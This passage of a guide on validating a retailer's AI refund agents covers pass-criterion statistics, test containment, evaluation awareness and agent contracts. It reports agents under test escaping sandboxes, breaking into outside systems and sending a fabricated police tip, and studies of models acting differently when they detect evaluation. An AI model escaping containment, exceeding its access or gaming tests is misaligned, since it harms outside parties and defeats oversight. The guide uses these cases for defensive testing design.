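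Teams now also use language models to draft hazard analyses, which makes long, fluent lists easy to produce. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards in the tool, including unlogged model calls and a report emailed before validation errors are resolved. A drafted list can be a good starting point if a named person has reviewed it and removed what doesn't apply.

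Someone judging a past review can test it in an hour by asking two of the reviewers, separately, who can cause the refund permission to be used. They then compare both answers with the trace in the file and with the payment service's access list, if it exists by then. If the reviewers name different people, or the access list contains an agent that the map leaves out, the retailer should repeat the review.

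## Pass criteria and the number of test runs they need

The design review produces a list of failures and a test for each, but the test results can't be judged until someone decides which ones count as a pass. The retailer has already set the main limit for the refund system, which is wrong refunds on at most 1% of requests. Turning that limit into a pass criterion requires statistics, because testers see a few hundred requests and the limit applies to the 10,000 that arrive every month.

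### Writing a criterion that can fail

A usable pass criterion specifies a bad outcome, its maximum rate, a confidence level and a number of runs, and the team writes down all four before testing. No system can fail a criterion like "the system handles refunds reliably", because a team can call almost any result reliable. The retailer might test 299 random requests from last quarter and pass the system only if none ends in a wrong refund. A system that gets 1% or more of its refunds wrong has at most a 5% chance of passing this test, so a pass shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

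"Wrong refund" needs a definition that two testers would apply the same way. It could cover any payment that goes to the wrong card, exceeds the approved amount, repeats an earlier refund or settles a claim the policy excludes. Refunds that the system wrongly refuses need a separate criterion.

Some published gates set only a pass rate, with no confidence level. For example, *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes approving an agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios, sending it to manual review between 80% and 95%, and rejecting it below 80%. An agent that passes 19 of 20 scenarios reaches 95%, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. If it passes 950 of 1,000, that upper limit is about 6%.

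Their trial at a Vietnamese bank also shows why the choice of which outcome to measure matters, since a plain pass rate gives a missed sanctions match the same weight as a clumsy reply. A screening agent in the trial processed 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

The team also has to decide which requests to count when it calculates the error rate. Suppose the refund system refers 40% of requests to staff. Only about 180 of 299 test requests then get an automatic decision, and even if all 180 decisions are correct, the test rules out only error rates above 1.7% among them. *READY or Not* (2026), on qualifying company agents for deployment, sets the referral threshold on development data and freezes it before running 375 new cases. It then calculates a 95% lower bound on success only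 for the cases that the system handled alone.

### The zero-failure rule

If the true rate of wrong refunds is ε, one request avoids the error with probability 1 − ε, and n independent requests all avoid it with probability (1 − ε)^n. At a rate of 1%, 100 requests in a row come out clean 37% of the time, so a clean hundred is poor evidence that the rate is lower. The team needs enough runs to push that chance down to 5%:

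0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That makes 299 runs. Dividing 3 by the maximum rate gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Maximum rate | Clean runs at 90% confidence | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Wrong refunds a month at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 500 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 200 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 598 | 50 |
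| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 10 |

A system that passes 299 runs may still make close to 100 wrong refunds a month. If the finance director is uneasy about that number, the retailer should lower the limit before testing.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use the same formula to decide when an agent may act without a person's approval. They criticise a common rule of thumb that grants this freedom after ten clean approvals, because ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence. That figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of the chance that the next action will fail.

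A zero-failure rule also rejects many good systems. One that gets only 0.1% of refunds wrong, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one error in 299 runs. The retailer can allow one failure if it tests more. The chance of no failure plus the chance of exactly one must then stay within 5%:

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473.

| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
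| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 39% |

Under all three plans, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. The longer plans mainly reduce the chance that a good system fails through bad luck, and they are usually worth running when each run costs a few cents. A system with a 0.5% failure rate will probably fail all three, so builders who aim only just below the limit should expect their system to be sent back.

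### Average success and consistency

A 1% error rate can arise in two ways. The system may have a 1% chance of failing on each request, or it may always fail on the same 1% of requests, such as orders with two identical items. Monthly losses are the same, but the repairs differ. Testers can find and fix the type of order that always fails. If errors are random, the same email can get a correct answer one day and a wrong one the next, and a dishonest customer can resend a refused claim until it is accepted.

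*τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), a benchmark for customer service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds. That suits programming, where tests can pick out the good attempt, but not customer service, where a retailer can't discard a bad payment after the agent has made it.

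If a task succeeds with probability p on each run, its pass^k is p^k. Testers don't know p, so they run the task n times, count c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Nine successes in ten runs with k = 5 gives 126/252, or 50%. The shortcut 0.9^5 gives 59%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut overstates consistency on average. They also warn against applying the formula to an overall pass rate. If half of the tasks always succeed and half always fail, the overall pass rate and pass^5 are both 50%, but 0.5^5 is 3%.

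The gap between average and consistent success can be large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on software repair tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average but only 15.5% five times out of five. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tested newer models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, reports that 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on "divert" decisions, meaning they got no task right all three times. On another class of decisions, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it got each task either right all three times or wrong all three times. An agent can therefore be perfectly consistent and still fail. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), treat consistency as one part of reliability, along with robustness, predictability and safety.

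For the refund system, the main criterion should use the average, because it determines the monthly loss. A pass^5 requirement on a smaller set of varied requests can then catch inconsistent decisions on the same request, which tempt people to resend claims.

### Reliability along a chain

If each of the four agents does its part correctly 98% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole chain handles 0.98^4, or about 92%, of requests correctly, leaving about 780 faulty cases a month. For the chain to reach 99%, each agent would have to be right 99.75% of the time, and showing that with 95% confidence takes 1,193 clean runs per agent. Showing 99% for the assembled system at the same confidence takes 299 clean runs. It therefore takes fewer runs to test the whole system against the limit and use the individual tests to find where faults come from.

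Shared errors raise the 92% in a plain chain, where every step has to be right. The chain is right on 98% of requests if all four agents fail on the same ones, and on exactly 92% if their errors never overlap. But shared errors do harm where one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes, as with the second checker in the design review.

Later checks also raise the figure by correcting errors. If they stop three quarters of the faulty cases before payment, about 1.9% of requests still end in a wrong refund. To reach 1%, they would have to stop 87%. Some errors need no correction because they do no financial damage. For example, an order number that doesn't exist halts the case. Multiplying the agents' rates gives a planning estimate, which the retailer shouldn't accept as evidence that the system passes a gate.

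### Why an attack criterion must count attempts

Unlike an honest customer, who writes once about a problem, an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a system blocks 98% of attempts, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

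The criterion should state how many attempts it assumes. For example, it might require that an attacker with 50 attempts have at most a 5% chance of obtaining an unauthorised payment. Each attempt must then succeed no more than 0.1% of the time, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 2,920 test attempts without a success. If the payment service locked an order after five rejected claims, the same 5% limit would require only 293 test attempts without a success, provided the attacker couldn't continue with another order or account.

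The formula is too optimistic if attackers can keep their progress between tries. Suppose an attacker must plant a false note in a case record and then use it to get a payment approved, and each step works 2% of the time. With 50 tries, the attacker has about a 2% chance of success if every failure means starting again, but a 26% chance if the planted note stays in the record.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses how keeping progress between attempts affects the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task in stages. The same arithmetic applies to attackers. In one example, evaluators test four stages ten times each and see no success. They can then be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the whole task is at most 1% over 169 attempts if every failure erases all progress, but over only 10 attempts if no progress is lost. Red-teamers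 should therefore record what progress an attacker keeps after a failed attempt.

### No regression on any route

A system's overall rate of unsafe actions can fall even as it becomes more vulnerable to one attack route. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the attack surface of AI agents, proposes the Unsafe Action Rate, the share of test scenarios in which the system takes an action that violates policy, and recommends reporting it separately for each attack route. Suppose a new version of the refund system cuts unsafe actions through customer emails from 6 in 100 scenarios to 1, but raises them through the returns policy page from 0 to 4. The average falls from 3% to 2.5%, even though attackers can now use a route that was closed before.

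The survey gives an example of a release rule in which the rate may not rise by more than 2 percentage points on any route, and it suggests a budget of, for instance, 100 trials per route. That is too few trials to apply this rule reliably. If both versions have a true rate of 5%, chance alone produces a rise of more than 2 points about one time in five. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the new version still passes about one time in four. Because the limit applies to each release separately, five releases that each raise the rate by 2 points would raise it by 10 in total. The retailer can compare each version with a fixed baseline, set an absolute ceiling for each route, and test every later version against all attacks that ever worked, requiring each attack to fail.

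Ordinary performance needs the same protection. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training. Its average score on retail tasks rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, but it did worse on 16 of 98 tasks. Some of those declines were probably noise, because only 10 changes, counting both gains and declines, were statistically clear.

Running both versions on the same scenarios helps to distinguish real regressions from random variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which ignores the scenarios where both versions get the same result and compares the number that improved with the number that got worse. If seven refund scenarios newly fail and two newly succeed, there is a 9% chance that two equally good versions would produce a split at least that bad. This isn't significant by the usual 5% standard, but it doesn't prove that nothing broke,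 so someone should look at the seven new failures.

Detecting a small change in an average score takes many test runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst scores from ten identical runs of a 500-task benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even with the model's random sampling switched off. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, a team needs to run the whole benchmark about 9 times per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between versions, and 36 times for a 1-point difference.

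### Repeated runs are not new cases

A team with 30 scenarios can reach 300 runs by repeating each one ten times. If all 300 runs are clean, they satisfy the 299-run rule, but the team has tested only 30 different requests. If the system always fails on emails in Polish and none of the 30 scenarios includes one, repeating them will not reveal the failure. If failures depend entirely on the type of request, 30 clean scenarios rule out only failure rates above 9.5%.

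Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty of an average into two parts. With M tasks and N runs of each, its variance is:

(τ² + σ²/N) / M

τ² measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and σ² how much results vary between runs of one task. More runs shrink only the second part. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, treating all 400 runs as separate evidence gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure was 7.3. For the 1% criterion the retailer should use 299 different requests once each, and keep repeated runs for measuring consistency.

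The requests should also resemble those the system will receive after launch, with the same share of difficult cases, and the system has to work as it will then. Taneja and Weber warn that records from a trial period with human approval can mislead. If a reviewer rejects the agent's bad actions, the clean record partly reflects the reviewer's work, and there will be no reviewer once the agent acts alone.

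### When a language model does the grading

Ordinary code can grade most refunds by comparing the payment ledger with the known correct amount and card, but the retailer might need a model to judge whether an email describes an item that was "damaged on arrival". Dehghantanha recommends fixed checks like the ledger comparison wherever possible, a separate grader where a model is unavoidable, and human checks on 10–20% of the labels. The system under test should never grade itself.

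That grader has an error rate of its own, with two parts. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong refunds that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct refunds that it lets pass. If 1% of refunds are wrong, the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity 98%, the grader flags 2.8% of refunds, and most of its flags are false alarms. With sensitivity s and specificity t, the team can recover the true rate w from the flagged rate f:

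w = (f + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such a correction and accounts for uncertainty from both the test cases and the human-labelled cases used to estimate the grader's errors. In experiments in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true value when the grader was substantially biased.

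A person can reread the few flagged refunds, so false alarms do little harm. Missed errors are more dangerous because they make a bad system look good. If 1% of refunds are wrong and the grader catches 80% of them, it flags only 0.8% of refunds, and the retailer needs 373 runs without a flag instead of 299. If the 80% comes from a test in which the grader caught 40 of 50 known wrong refunds, its true sensitivity could be as low as 68%, and the retailer would need about 440 runs. The human labels also contain mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that a team that treats them as the truth measures only how often the grader agrees with the person. Having two people label the difficult cases separately gives some idea of how common these mistakes are.

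### Criteria that change after a failure

Suppose the retailer plans 299 clean runs and one refund goes wrong. A plan of 473 runs with one failure allowed would also have been acceptable, so the team adds 174 runs, sees no more failures and passes the system. Each plan alone gives a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% a 5% chance of passing. Switching between them raises that chance to 7.6%, because the system has two ways to pass. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore require a separate calculation for any acceptance rule chosen after seeing results. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing agents trained by trial and error, recommends adding runs only while early results leave a pass achievable. That can save money, but here too the team has to fix the stopping rule in advance and calculate the error rate of the whole procedure.

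Repeating a failed test without repairing anything gives the system more chances to pass by luck. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. If the builders do repair the fault, they need new requests for the next test, since they have now studied the old ones. The test file should therefore list every attempt, including abandoned ones. It should also list the acceptable reasons for discarding a run, such as a power cut in the test environment, because people tend to find other reasons after a failure, such as "Nobody would really write an email like that."

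Testing many criteria at once creates a similar problem. Taneja and Weber calculate that an operator who makes 100 separate decisions at 95% confidence should expect about five wrong approvals if the true rate in every case is exactly at its limit. The retailer can demand higher confidence for the few outcomes that matter most. Showing with 99% confidence that an outcome occurs in less than 1% of runs takes 459 runs in which it never occurs.

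### Severe outcomes that sampling cannot rule out

Some failures are unacceptable even at rates too low to find by sampling. If one request in 100,000 made the system send a customer's payment details to a stranger, the retailer could expect about one such leak a year. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 runs without a leak. Small failure rates also add up over many actions. Taneja and Weber calculate that a 0.5% failure rate per action gives a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions.

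One scheme sorts agents' actions into 33 classes and never lets 13 of them run unattended, however long the agent's clean record is. These 13 include destructive commands, access to credentials and changes to access rights. A clean record may make a mistake less likely, but it doesn't make the action reversible.

For such outcomes, the pass criterion should be whether the block works. Testers can use the payment agent's own credentials to request a payment to a new account, a second refund on the same case and a payment without an approval. The payment service must refuse every time. Because ordinary code makes that decision, trying a few dozen well-chosen requests and reviewing the code provide stronger evidence than sending thousands of random emails that never reach the block.

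## The test environment: containing the agents and keeping the test realistic

A test environment must prevent real harm, and its results must carry over to production. These aims conflict because each connection that makes a test more realistic is also a route by which the test can affect the outside world. To learn whether the payment service refuses a forbidden payment, testers have to request one, and if the block is faulty, money leaves the account. A laptop with no connections would prevent that, but a refund system that works there has not been tested against slow replies from the payment company.

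### Containing the agents

*Securing AI testing environments*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate on 12 November 2026, gives official advice on containment to organisations that assess the cyber capabilities of models and agents or build them into cyber defence. It concentrates on higher-risk tests, in which agents can run code or use credentials, or testers have weakened the model's own safeguards. The refund agents don't write code or attack networks, but they hold credentials and read strangers' emails, so most of the advice suits them in a simpler form.

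The agency recommends threat modelling, which here means working out how agents could misuse their tools, permissions or network access during the test. The design review has already covered the refund system, but the test adds parts that were not in the design, such as a copy of the customer database and a tester's administrator account. The most likely accident is that someone copies last quarter's orders into the test database without removing the email addresses, and 299 real customers get emails saying that a refund is coming.

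Permissions in the test should be narrow, and credentials should expire soon and be easy to revoke. The retailer can issue keys that work only in the test environment and expire overnight. If a test key fails and somebody uses the production key instead, only a web address in a settings file keeps the test away from real money.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise limiting agents' network access to a strict allowlist of addresses and routing all permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. The refund test might need four entries: the supplier of the language model, the payment company's test service, an internal mailbox that catches outgoing email, and the log server. The agencies also suggest using infrastructure that a team discards after a single use. The retailer can get part of the benefit by restoring the order database from the same snapshot before every request. This also helps keep the runs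 independent, as the 299-run rule assumes. Otherwise, a refund left over from run 12 could change the result of run 13.

Agents should not be able to alter the record of what they did. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, recommends trusting the log of the system that receives a request and treating the agent's own account only as a claim. To check refunds, for example, testers would count the payments in the payment service's ledger. Testers can also plant what National Law Review calls canaries, such as a fake customer record that no request mentions and that sets off an alarm if an agent opens it. They should also keep records of refused calls, because an attempted payment to an unknown account is a finding even if no money moved.

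The Australian Signals Directorate also wants operators to test the emergency shutdown. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. A message asking the agents to stop would test only whether they obey, so the retailer could revoke the payment agent's credentials with ten cases in progress and watch the ledger for an hour.

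Tests also need an automatic stop, such as a ceiling on total payments, because human review can be too slow. OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In production the refund system handles about 14 requests an hour, so a 30-minute delay would let through seven refunds, or $1,400 at most, but a test can push through 299 requests in minutes.

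The Australian agency cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, just as reviewers don't accept an instruction as a control in the design review. An ordinary retailer can skip the most expensive measures, such as hardened virtual machines and having the strongest available models attack the containment, as long as its agents have no tool that runs code. If the builders add such a tool, the retailer should plan for a higher-risk test.

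### Agents under test that reached real systems

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, by TechRadar's count, and about half affected an outside party.

In the best-known incident, agents in an internal OpenAI cyber test escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models ran without their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected them to stay in the sandbox. The barriers between agents failed too. Homeland Security News Wire, citing an investigation by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and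 that about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI responded by pausing research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. It also removed many of the routes to the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Its red-teaming agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that on 20 September a model in training reached the web through a misconfigured server, and OpenAI suspended its main training for almost two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company no longer relies on sandboxing alone, so it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, uses several layers of isolation, and monitors most uses. A retailer would probably overlook the same supporting connections,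 such as error reports and login services, because people don't tend to think of them as part of the test.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that supposedly isolated evaluation environments had a live internet connection, although the models' instructions described a simulation, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. The agents therefore did not have to break out. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* attributes the error to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner and reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations in three incidents. Trying to reach an outside website from the test machines would have exposed the mistake. The false instruction may have made matters worse, because an agent has less reason to be careful with systems it has been told are imaginary. Anthropic has since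 disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, TechCentral.ie reports.

According to the consultancy Sibenco, Meta's incident, Anthropic's incidents and a second OpenAI case all arose in the environment of one outside testing firm, Irregular. One contractor's environment can therefore expose several clients, so a retailer that hires a testing firm should do its own check of the isolation. Google was slow to detect or confirm its incident, taking roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, TechRadar reports. The same article says that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. Someone who reads all outgoing messages at the end of each test day would find a message like that much sooner.

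To make its tests realistic, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. By 1 October, the institute could resume most of its evaluation work.

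Most of these cases were tests of highly capable models, some with weakened safeguards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* stresses that the company's research settings differ from those in which customers use released models. The cases are therefore weak evidence that a refund agent would break out of a sandbox, but much stronger evidence that experienced testers can be wrong about what their test machines can reach. A retailer with less experience should assume that it can be wrong too.

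### Mocked tools, replayed traffic, simulated users and staging

A team can imitate production in several ways. A mocked tool is a program that stands in for a real service and returns prepared answers. Replayed traffic is past requests that the system processes again. A simulated user is a language model that plays a customer with a given goal, as in the benchmark τ-bench. A full staging copy runs the same software as production but uses the payment company's test service instead of the live one.

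| Method | Main cost | Faults it can reveal | Faults it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mocked tools | A few hours of programming; each run is cheap | Bad decisions by agents, including after rare replies such as "card expired" | Anything the mock's author misunderstood about the real service |
| Replayed traffic | Removing personal data and checking old decisions | Failures on real spelling, languages and mixtures of cases | Conversations that take a different turn from the original |
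| Simulated users | A second model in every conversation; people to read a sample | Failures over several messages, such as a claim that keeps growing | Behaviour that real customers show and the model doesn't imitate |
| Full staging copy | Weeks of engineering, then upkeep after every production change | Wrong permissions, time-outs, mismatched units, duplicate messages | Faults that depend on real banks or on how customers respond |

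Mocks can hide errors because the same person often writes both the mock and the software that calls it. If that developer thinks the payment service expects dollars when it actually expects cents, both will use dollars, and every test will pass. The team can reduce this risk by regularly sending the same requests to the mock and to the payment company's test service and comparing the replies.

A team should also never mock the control it is testing. The check that blocks unapproved refunds sits in the payment service, so if a mock replaces that service, 2,920 failed attacks prove only that the mock works. A mock is good enough for tests of wording or policy decisions, and the savings allow more runs.

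Replays suit the 1% criterion best because they keep the real proportions of easy and hard cases. However, a replayed customer can't answer a new question. If the reader agent asks for a missing order number that the original clerk never requested, the replay can't continue. Testers could let a simulated user take over, but they should report those cases separately. Dropping them would remove many of the difficult requests from the sample. Testers should also check the recorded outcomes, since a clerk who paid a claim may have been wrong.

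OpenAI addressed a similar problem with an "offline world", a store of indexed web pages that agents can browse without touching live sites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. Stored pages keep the content realistic but can't react to what an agent does. For the refund system, reactions matter most at the payment service, so the retailer should spend its money on a working copy of that service.

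A sensible division is to develop with mocks, use simulated users to look for failures in long conversations, and run the 299 replayed requests in staging. Faults that the team causes on purpose, such as a lost reply from the payment service, also belong in staging.

### Whether tests before launch can be enough

Even a very good staging copy differs from the live system, and some researchers doubt that testing can close the gap. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, notes that agents that are safe alone may be unsafe together, and that scientists still have a limited understanding of how language models behave. On its view, every assessment therefore has limited validity, meaning how well it measures what it claims to measure, gives consistent results and agrees with real-world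 outcomes. Because pre-deployment tests alone cannot then give confident assurance, Reid and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence and exposing the system to real consequences in stages.

The argument is strongest for systems with open-ended tasks. For systems with narrow tasks, sampling theory is more useful than the argument might suggest. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that testers can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, although it is unclear how far results carry over to other contexts. A 299-run test with no failures is therefore good evidence about how the system will handle requests like last quarter's, including whether interactions between the agents will cause failures.

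Next quarter's requests will be different, however. Suppose the system gets 0.5% of familiar requests wrong, and a new product line brings in unfamiliar requests that make up a tenth of the total. The retailer exceeds its 1% limit if the system gets more than 5.5% of the unfamiliar ones wrong (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%). Requests will also change if customers learn that the system pays any claim containing the phrase "damaged on arrival". More people will then use the phrase, and a replay of requests from before the launch cannot include their claims.

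The argument applies less to limits that ordinary code enforces. The payment service compares each refund with an approval and stops paying refunds at $20,000 a day, whether or not the emails are familiar. Testers can confirm before launch that these checks work, provided production uses the same code and settings. So the retailer can be confident about its maximum daily loss, but it should treat its error rate as provisional until live results confirm it, which is one purpose of a pilot.

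Mocks, simulated customers and replays can give consistent results and still all miss the same problem if they derive from the same 300 past emails. Consistent results are stronger evidence when the sources differ, for example when customer service staff write some of the cases from memory.

### Evaluation awareness

Some models behave differently when they detect a test, a tendency researchers call evaluation awareness. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warned in May 2026 that agents may change their behaviour to get good results when evaluated.

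In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Models and people were both better at spotting tests when the transcripts showed agents at work. The study did not establish that models acted on this recognition.

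Bronson Schoen and colleagues gave evidence for that further step in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, when they reasoned that they were being evaluated. The scenarios tempted models to misbehave, so the rates don't transfer to refunds. Both studies used models that have since been surpassed, but there is little reason to expect newer models to be worse at recognising tests.

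Deliberate deception is probably not the main concern for an ordinary business system. In 2025, Reid and colleagues judged that most organisational risks came from models that were not capable enough, though they advised readers to watch for evidence of deception. But an agent can treat artificial data differently without any hidden motive. If every test order costs exactly $100 and belongs to "Test Customer", the checker may reject the claims as fake, or approve them all because they look like a demonstration.

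More test runs do not fix this problem. Suppose the system issues wrong refunds on 0.2% of requests that look like tests and 2% of those that look real. It has a 55% chance of passing a 299-run test without an error, and once deployed it would issue 200 wrong refunds a month. Running ten times as many tests would only let the team measure the 0.2% error rate more precisely.

The team can test for the effect directly. It takes 200 realistic requests and makes a second version of each, adding obvious signs of a test, such as an address at example.com, but keeping the facts of the claim the same. It runs both versions and compares the two decisions for each request. Agents' decisions can also vary between identical runs, so the team runs the realistic set a second time to measure normal variation. If the signs of a test change more decisions than repetition does, the earlier results are suspect.

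It is also useful to check the agents' recorded reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that the agents did not suspect a test. OpenAI notes that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not. Instructions should define the agents' task and limits without saying that the environment is simulated, because saying so makes the test less realistic and, as Anthropic's case showed, may be false.

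### Readiness check for the refund system

Before the first run, someone who did not build the test environment should carry out these checks and record the results.

| Subject | Check | Ready if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Send a $1 refund through the test system | It appears in the test ledger and nowhere in the live accounts |
| Messages | Make the system email a colleague's private address | The internal mailbox catches the message |
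| Credentials | Present every test key to the live payment service with a harmless query | The service rejects all of them |
| Network | Try to reach an outside website from every test machine, and list supporting connections such as error reports | The gateway blocks and logs each attempt, and every remaining connection has a reason |
| Customer data | Search the test database for real addresses and card numbers | The search finds none |
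| Reset | Run one request, restore the database and run it again | The second run starts with no trace of the first |
| Records | Try to edit the logs with each agent's credentials | Every attempt fails and leaves an entry |
| Shutdown | Revoke the payment agent's credentials with ten cases in progress | No new payment starts, and the team can account for any already under way |
| Match with production | Compare model versions, instructions, permissions and returns policy | A named person has approved every difference |
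| Signs of a test | Ask a colleague to sort 40 anonymised cases, half of them real and half written for the test | The colleague gets fewer than 26 right; guessing reaches 26 only about 4% of the time |

The sorting exercise uses a person in place of a model, so it can reveal clumsy test data but can't prove that a model would see no difference. If the exercise fails, testers should improve the data before the results count towards a gate. If a check fails in the rows on money, messages, credentials, network or shutdown, all testing should stop until somebody fixes the fault.

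If an outside firm runs the environment, the retailer should still run the network and credential checks itself. It should repeat the whole list after any change to the environment. National Law Review's summary of the federal practices adds a step after an incident, which is to replay the recorded sequence of events and verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

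## Validating each agent on its own, by people who did not build it

In Bagheri's second gate, "validated independently" can mean either testing each agent separately from the others or using testers who neither built the agent nor answer to those who did. Both practices are worth adopting.

Testing each agent separately exposes faults that the rest of the system hides. Suppose the checker approves refunds on orders the retailer has already refunded. In the assembled system, ordinary code stops the second payment, so the ledger looks right and nobody learns of the fault until someone changes that code. Independent testers protect against the builders' misunderstandings and their wish to launch. If a developer believes the 30-day return period starts on the order date, when the policy starts it on delivery, the same mistake will end up in both the checker's instructions and the expected answers,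 so the tests won't catch it.

A retailer can have either safeguard without the other. That developer tested the checker alone and still missed the error. An outside firm that tested only whole requests would have no stake in the result, but it could easily miss the duplicate approvals.

### The agent's contract

Testers need an agent contract to test against. This document sets out what the agent receives and produces, which tools it may use, what it must refuse and when it must pass a case to a person. Much of it can come from the design review's map of handoffs and list of permissions.

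Tuan and Sanyal propose a formal version called an operational envelope. It lists the permitted actions, the subject area, the properties that must hold in every run, the regulations that apply and the level of autonomy. In their example, an agent that works on money-laundering rules may flag a transaction, file a report or escalate, but it may not approve a loan and must never tell customers that it has reported them. Autonomy has four levels, from suggesting actions to acting alone and reporting afterwards, and each higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. The envelope doesn't specify the form of inputs and outputs, which a multi-agent system also needs because one agent's output is the next one's input.

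For the checker, the contract might look like this.

| Clause | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs | A case number, which the checker uses to load the order, the item, the reason and the quoted complaint |
| Outputs | Exactly one of three: an approval with order, item, amount and expiry time; a refusal that cites a policy clause; a referral to staff with a reason |
| Permitted tools | Read one order, read one case record, read the returns policy, write one approval |
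| Must refuse | Claims outside the policy, whatever the complaint says |
| Must refer to staff | Amounts above $200, missing or contradictory records, damage it cannot judge from the description |
| Assumes | Ordinary code has confirmed that the order exists and belongs to the sender |

People often forget the last row. If the retailer reuses the checker for telephone claims without the code that identifies the sender, the checker will approve refunds for anyone who can quote an order number. PwC, which sells validation services, recommends in *Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025) reassessing an agent each time a company reuses it, to confirm that its assumptions still hold.

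### What to test

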